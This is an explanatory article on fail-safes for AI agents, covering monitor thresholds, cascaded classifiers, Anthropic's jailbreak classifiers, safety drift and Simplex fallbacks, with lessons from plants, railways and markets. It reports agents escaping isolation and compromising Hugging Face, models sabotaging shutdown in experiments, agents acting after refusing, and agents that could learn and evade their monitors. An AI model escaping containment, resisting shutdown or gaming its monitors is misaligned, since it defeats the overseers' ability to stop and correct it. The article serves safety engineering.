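# Fail-safes for advanced AI systems and why they are hard to configure

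## What a fail-safe is and what it must prevent

A fail-safe is a mechanism that moves a system to a safe state when it detects a fault or danger, or when the mechanism itself loses power or signal. The safe state is one in which the designers expect the system to do no further harm, such as a train standing with its brakes on, a pump without power, or a software account without permissions. A train driver, for example, keeps a hand or foot on a sprung control, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses and lets go. Designers choose in advance what state the system will enter when it fails, but the fail-safe does not prevent the failure itself.

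Researchers and lawmakers want something similar for advanced AI, especially for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, accounts or machines with little human involvement at each step. An agent can move money, delete files or run equipment, so its mistakes take effect before anyone has reviewed them. The popular name for the safeguard is "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a policy explainer from Georgetown University's technology research centre CSET, uses the term for any means of rapidly shutting down a process that seems to be contributing to an ongoing harm. It names the shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants as the established version. Those systems are a good place to start because a switch is only one of their parts.

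### The working chain in a chemical plant

A chemical plant has a control system that keeps pressure, temperature and flow within their normal range. It also has separate shutdown equipment for disturbances that the control system cannot handle. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides this equipment into sensors, a "logic solver" (a dedicated controller) and final elements such as valves and motors, which physically change what the plant is doing.

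One of her examples protects a tank against too much pressure. A transmitter measures the pressure and sends the reading, called the signal, to the logic solver. The logic solver compares the signal with a trigger threshold, the value at which the fail-safe acts. The tank has two thresholds. At the lower one, labelled "high", an alarm alerts the operators. At the upper one, "high high", the logic solver acts without human input. It sends a command, often by switching off its output, to a small electrically operated valve, which changes position and makes a large shutdown valve close. This closure is the stopping action, and it puts the tank in its safe state.

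The gap between the two values gives people time to intervene, but engineers do not rely heavily on them to do so. HSE, the British safety regulator, assumes in its guidance that even in a well-designed system an operator will fail to act correctly about one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes a 2014 accident at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Several alarms sounded, but staff attributed the high pressure to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, and a release of toxic methyl mercaptan killed four workers. HSE also asks for adequate margins between normal operation, the trip setting and the true safety limit. If the trip setting is too near normal operation, ordinary fluctuations will shut down the plant, and if it is too near the limit, the valve may not close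 in time.

The shutdown equipment can itself break, so designers arrange the valve to stay open only while current holds it open. A cut cable or a dead controller then closes the valve, just as a dangerous reading would. Perez describes this "de-energize-to-trip" design as dominant industry practice, though the technical standard does not require it. The drawback is that any loose wire also stops production.

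The trick works only when the plant becomes safe by losing something, such as power or inflow, and this limit matters a good deal for AI. HSE calls such stops passive and contrasts them with active ones, in which something must keep running to make the plant safe, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that slows a reaction. An active stop fails when its power or water fails. The 2013 railway disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, involved a stop that was partly active. A crew had parked an oil train on a slope, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. After a fire in the engine, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air leaked from the brakes, and hours after the crew had parked the train, it rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

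Shutdowns can also have several levels. On the offshore platforms that Lundteigen describes, a process shutdown closes valves and halts rotating equipment but leaves the electricity on. An emergency shutdown can cut the main power and start an emergency generator. At the highest level, the crew prepares to evacuate. Each level automatically triggers the ones below it.

Restart is the last step in the chain. HSE advises that a trip should not reset itself unless someone has justified that choice, since a reading can drop back below the threshold while its cause persists. Restarting can also require much more evidence than stopping. Perez reports that the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of a second crash and before any finding of cause. It lifted the order in November 2020, after setting out the corrective work that every aircraft needed before it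 could fly again.

### Missed stops and false stops

A fail-safe can go wrong in two opposite ways: it can fail to act when it should (a missed stop), or act when nothing dangerous is happening (a false stop). The red button beside an escalator is a simple example of a fail-safe that can do both, because a passer-by takes the place of the sensor and the logic solver.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, next to Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. About twelve people walked past, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, and roughly 18 minutes went by before someone called for help. By Perez's account, a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then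 reminded the public, in a statement that The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes, that anyone can press the "STOP" button at the top and bottom of each escalator. The danger was in plain sight and the people who walked past needed no permission to press the button, but none of them stopped the escalator.

Other accidents that summer went differently. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June case in which loose clothing trapped a rider, passers-by pressed the button, and crews freed the person unhurt. At Davis station itself, a rider fell in July and the person ahead hit the emergency stop. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported a hand injury. Perez puts the delay in that case at about two minutes and says the authority had already run a campaign about the buttons. A few accidents cannot show that the campaign worked, but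 they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how soon somebody presses the button.

Making the button as prominent and easy to press as possible has a drawback, because the stop can hurt people too. An escalator slows gradually for routine halts, but the emergency button stops it at once, so a needless press can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise its buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Perez gives no count of injuries from needless presses, so it is hard to judge how much harm they do. Railways keep better records of misuse. One British operator logged 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

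A more conspicuous stop button reduces missed stops but causes more false ones. Moving a pressure threshold up or down also trades one error for the other. To reduce both errors, designers need a signal that better distinguishes danger from normal operation. A gentler stop would make false stops less disruptive.

### From the escalator to the AI agent

Perez describes four cases, each of which makes stopping difficult in a new way. The escalator is the baseline. Anyone nearby can see the hazard, a layperson knows enough to act, and stopping is generally safe, so the law can focus on making the button easy to find and punishing misuse.

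Shutting down a process plant is itself dangerous. The plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to avoid. They must bring the plant down in a set order, and US rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". An ordinary employee who notices a danger may refuse work that seems likely to kill, but has no general right to stop the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California changed its refinery rules so that any employee may recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit may order one. A fail-safe can also become a target. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because the controllers went into their safe state and shut the plant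 down.

Railway fail-safes also require coordination, because a halted train endangers the trains behind it until someone warns them. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stranded train had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile to lay detonators, small charges that exploded under the wheels of the next train. A driver who heard one had to stop, then go on cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Similarly, the plant's valve moves to its safe position when it loses current.

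Coordination can also fail when people don't know how a fail-safe works, as with modern passenger alarms on trains. Pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This design is sensible, but passengers may not know about it. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them so. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

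An AI agent combines all these difficulties. Its activity is spread across a model, the software that carries out the model's requests, cloud services and user accounts. The developer, the company using the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it. Tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent may still be carried out after the halt. Unlike a plant or train, a sufficiently capable agent can also model the mechanism meant to stop it and act to defeat it.

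Perez's main evidence that this happens outside the laboratory is an incident in July 2026. During an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, run with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and escaped onto the internet. Some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is strong evidence that agents can get around containment, but weaker evidence that they resist being stopped, since Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in experiments, but Perez concedes that the scenarios were stylised and that the models often suspected they were being tested, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

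Agents can also stop too readily, and an attacker can trigger such a false stop deliberately. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

When an AI agent "sends an email", the model only produces a request, and ordinary software with access to the account does the sending. Perez points out that a person with the right authority can therefore halt that software, whatever the model produces, by revoking a password or digital key, closing the account or cutting the connection.

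### What the stop has to prevent

The harms differ enormously in size. Poor performance is ordinary failure whose harm is limited and repairable, such as a wrong answer, a broken program build or a needless refusal. A catastrophic outcome is harm so large or irreversible that nobody can learn from it by trial and error. An agent deleting the wrong file because it misremembered the path is a case of poor performance, provided a backup exists. As an example of a catastrophic outcome, Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computation and so shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Even a stop that worked perfectly could come too late, because the plants would need days to recover and the population would have no other supply.

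Poor performance happens often enough that operators can count false and missed stops and adjust the threshold, but catastrophes are too rare for this method. The two may also look alike at first. An unexpected connection to an outside server, for example, may come from a faulty script or from an agent breaking out, and one mechanism may have to handle both.

Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system, and it can occur without a catastrophe. While the July intrusion was under way, OpenAI's oversight was not constraining the agents responsible. Hugging Face stopped the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Catastrophic harm can also come from a fully obedient system if the person using it wants that harm. Loss of control is so serious because it prevents operators from correcting a fail-safe that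 failed to stop the system when it should have. If the threshold for stopping proved too high, they can lower it only if they still control the system.

### The kinds of safeguard and what configuring them covers

Proposed safeguards for advanced AI fall into six broad kinds. Some are fail-safes in the strict sense, while others act before anything has gone wrong and so reduce the reliance on fail-safes.

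- **Monitors** watch an agent's actions, outputs or internal activity and trigger a stop when a measured signal crosses a threshold.
- **Fallbacks** are the simpler or more restricted systems, procedures or people that take over after a stop.
- **Restricted access** keeps certain tools, accounts and networks out of an agent's reach, whether or not anyone has noticed a danger.
- **Limits written into the objective**, such as an impact penalty, subtract reward when a system changes the world more than its task needs.
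- **Designs for accepting shutdown** address the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its off switch.
- **Shutdown from outside** lets a developer, an infrastructure company or a government cut off computing power, connections or permissions without the agent's cooperation.

Configuring a safeguard means choosing what to measure, where to set the threshold, what to stop, what to fall back to, who decides and when to restart. Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its servers. It might measure the agent's attempts to reach addresses outside an approved list. A threshold of one attempt will halt work over every mistyped address, while a threshold of a hundred may leave time for a break-in. The stop could cover one agent, every copy of it, or the digital key that all the copies share. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking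 for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident, and finding out who controls it, how to contact them and how to verify that it worked. The fallback might be an engineer on the night shift, or a frozen configuration that keeps the servers running without changes. Software would act at once on whatever it measures, while a person will sometimes misread the alarm, and the company has to allow for that. The company could restart the agent after a set time, when an engineer approves, or once the cause is fully explained, but a longer wait makes each false stop more disruptive.

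## Monitors that trigger a stop and how their thresholds are set

A monitor does for an AI agent what the transmitter and logic solver do for a pressurised tank. It turns what it measures, such as the command the agent is about to run, into a numerical score. If the score exceeds the trigger threshold, software blocks the command, cuts off the agent's text, pauses the agent for human review, or ends the session. The idea predates today's agents. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) cites Nick Bostrom's proposal for "tripwires" that would shut a system down if it appeared to behave dangerously. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a system should gain autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and someone responsible for dealing with the alarm.

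Operators usually cannot calculate a monitor's threshold the way engineers calculate the pressure at which a tank will burst, because most monitor scores have no such physical meaning. Many monitors are classifiers, models trained to sort examples into categories such as harmful and harmless. A score of 0.7 may mean only that an action looks more like the harmful training examples than an action scoring 0.6 does. The operator therefore has to count the errors each threshold produces. Suppose a team runs its monitor over 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless actions from its records. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags 95 of the harmful actions and 300 of the harmless ones. At 0.9, it flags 70 harmful actions and 10 harmless ones. The higher threshold avoids 290 false stops but misses 25 more harmful actions, so the team needs to know how bad each kind of error is to choose between them.

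### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the monitor has measured. Let C_false be the cost of stopping a harmless action and C_missed the cost of letting a harmful one through, and assume for now that a correct stop costs nothing. Stopping then costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, because the operator pays only if the action was harmless. Carrying on costs p × C_missed. Stopping is cheaper when

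(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If a false stop wastes $5 of an engineer's time and a missed stop costs $495 to repair, the threshold is 5/(5 + 495), or 1%, so the operator should stop an action even if it is 98% likely to be harmless. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the threshold falls if false stops become cheaper or missed stops become more expensive. It approaches zero when a missed stop would be catastrophic.

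Even a correct stop often does some harm, as in the chemical plant example. If that harm is C_stop, the same reasoning gives a threshold of C_false / (C_false + C_missed − C_stop). The threshold rises as stopping becomes more harmful, and once a correct stop does as much harm as it prevents, there is no reason to stop.

The rule requires a judgment of how bad each error is, and developers handle this in different ways. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) calls the threshold a policy decision and suggests a lower one for a medical agent than for a coding assistant. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, avoided putting a number on the harm of a missed stop when it built a monitor for weapons-related conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how it capped the rate of false stops and then looked for the thresholds that caught the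 most attacks within the caps. This is practical because a company can count needless refusals but can hardly quantify the harm of helping someone make a weapon. Setting a cap still means weighing one error against the other, since a developer that will not go from 0.5% extra refusals to 1% has judged that the additional attacks it would catch are not worth the annoyance.

### Rare harms and false alarms

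The probability p depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the cases the monitor checks that are harmful. Suppose agents take a million actions, one of which is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It will very probably flag the harmful action, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so p after an alarm is only about 0.1%. By the cost rule, stopping at every alarm makes sense only if a missed stop is at least 1,000 times as bad as a false one.

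A second check can greatly improve these odds. Suppose its errors are independent of the monitor's, and it confirms 1% of the false alarms and 95% of the real ones. About 10 false alarms then remain, against an average of 0.94 real ones (0.99 × 0.95). Roughly one alarm in twelve is now real, so stopping is worthwhile if a missed stop does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false one. However, the monitor and the check together catch only 94% of harmful actions, down from 99% for the monitor alone.

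The result in this example depends largely on the second check being independent of the monitor. If the check had the same weaknesses as the monitor and wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms, 200 would remain, and only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

The second check can be slow and use a lot of computation, because it runs on about a thousand actions instead of a million. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a layer that needed little computation rejected the vast majority of candidates and left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones.

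Anthropic has measured a cascade on real agent actions. Its programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves individual actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast yes-or-no filter that is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full cascade 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with the full cascade.

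The careful check confirmed about 5% of the false alarms and about 89% of the real ones. That is worse on both counts than the invented check above, but still very useful. The 17% figure is uncertain. It represents roughly nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Changing the classifier's instructions did not fix this without doing more harm than good.

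Some false stops are acceptable in auto mode because each one causes little disruption. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. At a false-stop rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that submits 100 harmless actions to the classifier has about a one in three chance of at least one false stop, so many long tasks would never finish if every false stop ended the session.

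Later changes reduced the number of attacks the classifier missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands that researchers planted in a study. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The same push of code can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes, so this context should reduce both missed attacks and false stops. But Anthropic gives no corresponding rate of false stops, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall.

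### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related conversations

Sharma and colleagues built their monitor to stop people from using Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is not, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write large numbers of example conversations, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One scores what the user has written, and the other scores Claude's reply, updating the score with every token (a word or piece of a word). If that score crosses the threshold, the reply stops.

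The history of this system shows how much a threshold can shift the balance between robustness and usability. The researchers put robustness first in an early prototype. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours, by the researchers' estimate, attacking it for money, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, and no company could sell a product that refused that many requests.

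For the next version, the team greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, enlarged the training data, switched to a smaller model that needed less computing, and reset the thresholds. They tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within set limits, one of which allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false stops on a public collection of longer conversations. The new version blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, while Claude alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computing required by 23.7%. People attacked the prototype, but software generated the attacks on the second version, so the results do not show whether the second version was less robust against a determined person.

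An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets the false stops. Sharma and colleagues report a larger rise in false stops on chemistry questions. Most users would hardly notice such a monitor, but it might often interrupt a working chemist, because a much larger share of a chemist's questions are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

The prototype test also exposed a fault in the stopping action. The classifier flagged the replies one tester received, but an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag, so the tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

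A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation the monitor needs. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads each reply together with the question, since some replies are harmful only in context. This increased the computation by 50%, so they put a lighter filter in front. In the final design, the filter is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations (the numbers it produces while processing text). The model produces these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Its score is a running average over recent tokens, which prevents a single odd word from triggering it. When the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

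The researchers ran this design on real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one escalation in a hundred ended in a flag. Users would have found the probe intolerable if every escalation had meant a refusal. The probe's and classifier's errors were also more independent than those of two separate classifiers, a property the base-rate example relied on.

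The team compared four designs, with computing cost measured relative to the older pair of classifiers:

| Design | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and reply | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
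| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a large and convincing reduction in added computation, from 23.7% for the 2025 version to about 1%. The other gains are less certain. Anthropic presents the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop seems to have come from changes other than the probe. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two before it. The claim that it is more robust is based on one serious vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate found for the small and large classifiers, that many attempts would have turned up one or two, so chance could explain the difference.

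### Scores on unfamiliar inputs

The cost rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten actions scored at 10% is harmful. A team can check this on its own records, but the score may not stay calibrated in a new setting.

A change in the base rate of harmful actions is enough to make a monitor miscalibrated. Suppose a team calibrates a monitor where one action in 100 is harmful, and some pattern of behaviour gets a score of 50%. The pattern raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 1:1, so it multiplies them by 99. The company then uses the same monitor where one action in 10,000 is harmful. The pattern is still equally good evidence, but it now raises the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:101. The monitor's score is still 50%, but the true probability is about 1%.

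The inputs can change too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for detecting when a system meets data unlike the data its designers prepared for. Designers claim that a system is safe only under specified conditions, called its operating domain. In one common kind of change, "covariate shift", the mix of inputs p(x) changes while the correct answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. An example is a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. The streets hold the same kinds of objects, but the model learned to recognise them in daylight.

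A detector of unfamiliar inputs is also a monitor, with its own score and threshold. A simple one measures how far an input is from the nearest training examples, and the system hands over to something more cautious when that distance exceeds the threshold. If the designers set the threshold too high, the system keeps relying on the main monitor's scores when they are no longer meaningful.

A detector that measures distance from the training data will not find every gap. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that reads traffic signs. If the car was built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside its operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training data may include too few pictures of it. The car may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training data. The detector should flag the Chinese sign, and perhaps the rare one, but it will probably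 miss the sign the car failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training data.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a test of a monitor attached to a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor's rule was that while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the detector must report one with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times without any sign of a fault, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It missed the other two because the rule was designed to detect wavering confidence, and the detector had confidently mistaken the pedestrian for something else, such as a statue.

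Yang and Wang also recorded no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, but they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, or one drive in 28. A car that braked for no reason that often would be dangerous, so 100 drives without a false alarm are weak evidence that the threshold is fit for the road.

### Harm from steps that are each acceptable

A monitor that scores actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. It searches the customer database, reads emails containing personal details, saves them to a working file and sends a message through an outside email service. Each step is reasonable, but the message includes the raw customer data. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this "safety drift", and their monitor is meant to predict it before the last step.

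The monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve fixed rules convert this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, sending data irreversibly over a network after reading sensitive files counts as a violation. The researchers then model the levels as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current one. They estimated these chances from 285 recorded runs of a Claude agent in a simulated office.

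The prediction comes from multiplying the chances along each path and adding the results. An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of rising to elevated. At the elevated level, the chance of a violation is 7% per step. The agent's chance of a violation within two steps is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%. Over five steps it is 46%. The monitor intervenes when the predicted probability passes its threshold. The check takes less than a microsecond because the monitor only looks up a number in a table.

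On 72 further runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe ones (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing it the last three steps raised false stops (to 47.1%) more than detection (to 57.9%). Dhodapkar and Pishori also varied their monitor's threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 and found that settings around 0.4 to 0.5 kept detection above 90% and false stops below 15%.

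These results are less impressive than they look, because the type of task almost entirely predicts whether a run ends in a violation. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in one, as did 80 of the 100 on data handling, but only six of the 157 on system administration and debugging did. A rule that flagged every research, communication and data-handling task before it began would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), which is about as good as the monitor. The definition of a violation is also crude. It depends on which tools the agent used and not on what it wrote, so an agent that removed the personal details before sending its email still counted as a violator.

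At the mild level, the chance of a violation within five steps is 85% in communication tasks but less than 5% in system administration. A threshold based on the pooled figure of 46% would halt too many agents doing system administration and act too late on those doing communication tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore give each type of task its own probabilities, so the monitor also has to recognise the type of task correctly.

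They also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised for long enough. They derived this from their model, which assumes that a violation is permanent and always remains possible, rather than observing it. In practice tasks end, so an agent may finish without committing a violation.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the same term for a different failure. Several models refused a malicious request in words, then began inspecting files and in some cases made changes. The software around the model treated the refusal as more text and kept prompting the model for the next action. Fixing this is simpler than predicting drift, because the software can treat a refusal as a stop signal and end the task.

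### When a threshold changes the behaviour it watches

In the examples so far, the position of the threshold has not affected the behaviour being monitored, but in stock markets it can. US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading, after the crash of October 1987 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). China adopted its own on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

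Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. on Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7% and the market closed. On Thursday the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading had resumed. The regulator suspended the circuit breakers that evening, after they had been in force for four trading days.

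The suspected cause is the "magnet effect". A trader who wants to sell sometime today and sees the index nearing the threshold has reason to sell at once, before a halt makes selling impossible. If many traders do this, their sales push the index past the threshold and trigger the halt they feared.

To test this, Jian and colleagues examined second-by-second prices of share index futures (contracts on the future value of an index). As the index fell towards a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, and traders demanded more immediate trades while the supply of offers stayed about the same. Distance to the threshold had no such effect in a comparison period before the rule, even though the index also fell steeply then. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model of a market and supporting data to reach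 a similar conclusion, that price swings grow sharply near the threshold and make a halt more likely. Jian and colleagues found no such rise in ordinary volatility or in the tendency of prices to fall, but their volatility measure leaves out sudden jumps, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The magnet effect was probably not the only cause of the selling in China. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), written that week at a Bank of Finland research institute, notes that a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, which gave investors a separate reason to sell. The evidence also covers only two days of halts, and Jian and colleagues acknowledge that studies of other markets have reached different conclusions about whether the effect exists. Still, the Chinese regulator itself concluded that the circuit breaker had amplified the swings, and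 Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that it failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment.

The settings were poor even without a magnet effect. BOFIT calculates that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, so the threshold was well within the range of recent turbulence. The gap between 5% and 7% was also too small. The pause was supposed to give traders time to think, but when it ended, a move of only two more percentage points would stop trading for the day.

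The traders could react as they did because they knew both thresholds and could watch the index approach them. An AI agent that can model its monitor might react too, so Babcock and colleagues suggest designing its environment so that it cannot learn which tripwires exist. But secrecy makes false stops more disruptive. Claude Code tells the agent why it has blocked an action, because an agent that knows the reason can usually find an acceptable alternative. It limits consecutive blocks to three in case the agent uses the explanation to keep pursuing the same result.

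## What the system falls back to after a stop

How safe a stop is depends on the state it leaves the system in. A train that halts with its brakes on is usually safe, but an aeroplane cannot halt in the air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of aircraft whose safe state is a circle that they can keep flying. Software agents are often more like the aeroplane, because a half-finished task can be worse than one never started.

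### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often want to use a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, meaning that nobody can prove it meets its requirements. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture to let them do this safely. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting problem. A team has a fast sorting program that it cannot verify and a slow one that it can. The team lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete anything. A simple check then confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, though a bug in the fast program can delay it.

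Driving or flying is harder to protect, because there may be no way to check whether a command is correct and no way to take it back. Simplex therefore checks only whether the command would leave the machine in a condition that a simpler controller could handle. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, which nobody has verified, is normally in charge. It can be a neural network or a person.
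- A high-assurance controller is simple enough to verify and serves as the fallback.
- A decision module, also verified, checks each command and switches to the fallback when necessary.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses rules from the 747, where they had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane in conditions where the secondary one can fly it stably.

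The decision module has to act before anything goes wrong. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it meets every safety constraint, and "recoverable" if the fallback could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable.

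Engineers can calculate the recoverable states only if they have a good model of the machine. In slides that share the title of Sha's 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo notes that chemical processes often lack a precise model, so engineers may have to find the recoverable states by experiment. The guarantee also requires the fallback and the decision module to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the decision module, nothing can switch control to the fallback. As one remedy, Sha describes building the fallback directly into a separate chip.

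### Why the switch must come early

A braking calculation shows what determines the switching point. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards an obstacle, the safeguard needs time t to detect the danger and apply the brakes, and the brakes slow the car at a rate a. The car needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while they do, so the switch must come at least 35 metres from the obstacle. If detection takes a second longer, the distance rises to 55 metres. With the original delay but brakes half as strong, it rises to 60 metres.

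The decision module also has to allow for what the faulty controller might do during the delay. If the controller could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² for that half-second, the car would need about 39 metres instead of 35. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the common approach of shrinking the recoverable region by the most that the state could change in one time step.

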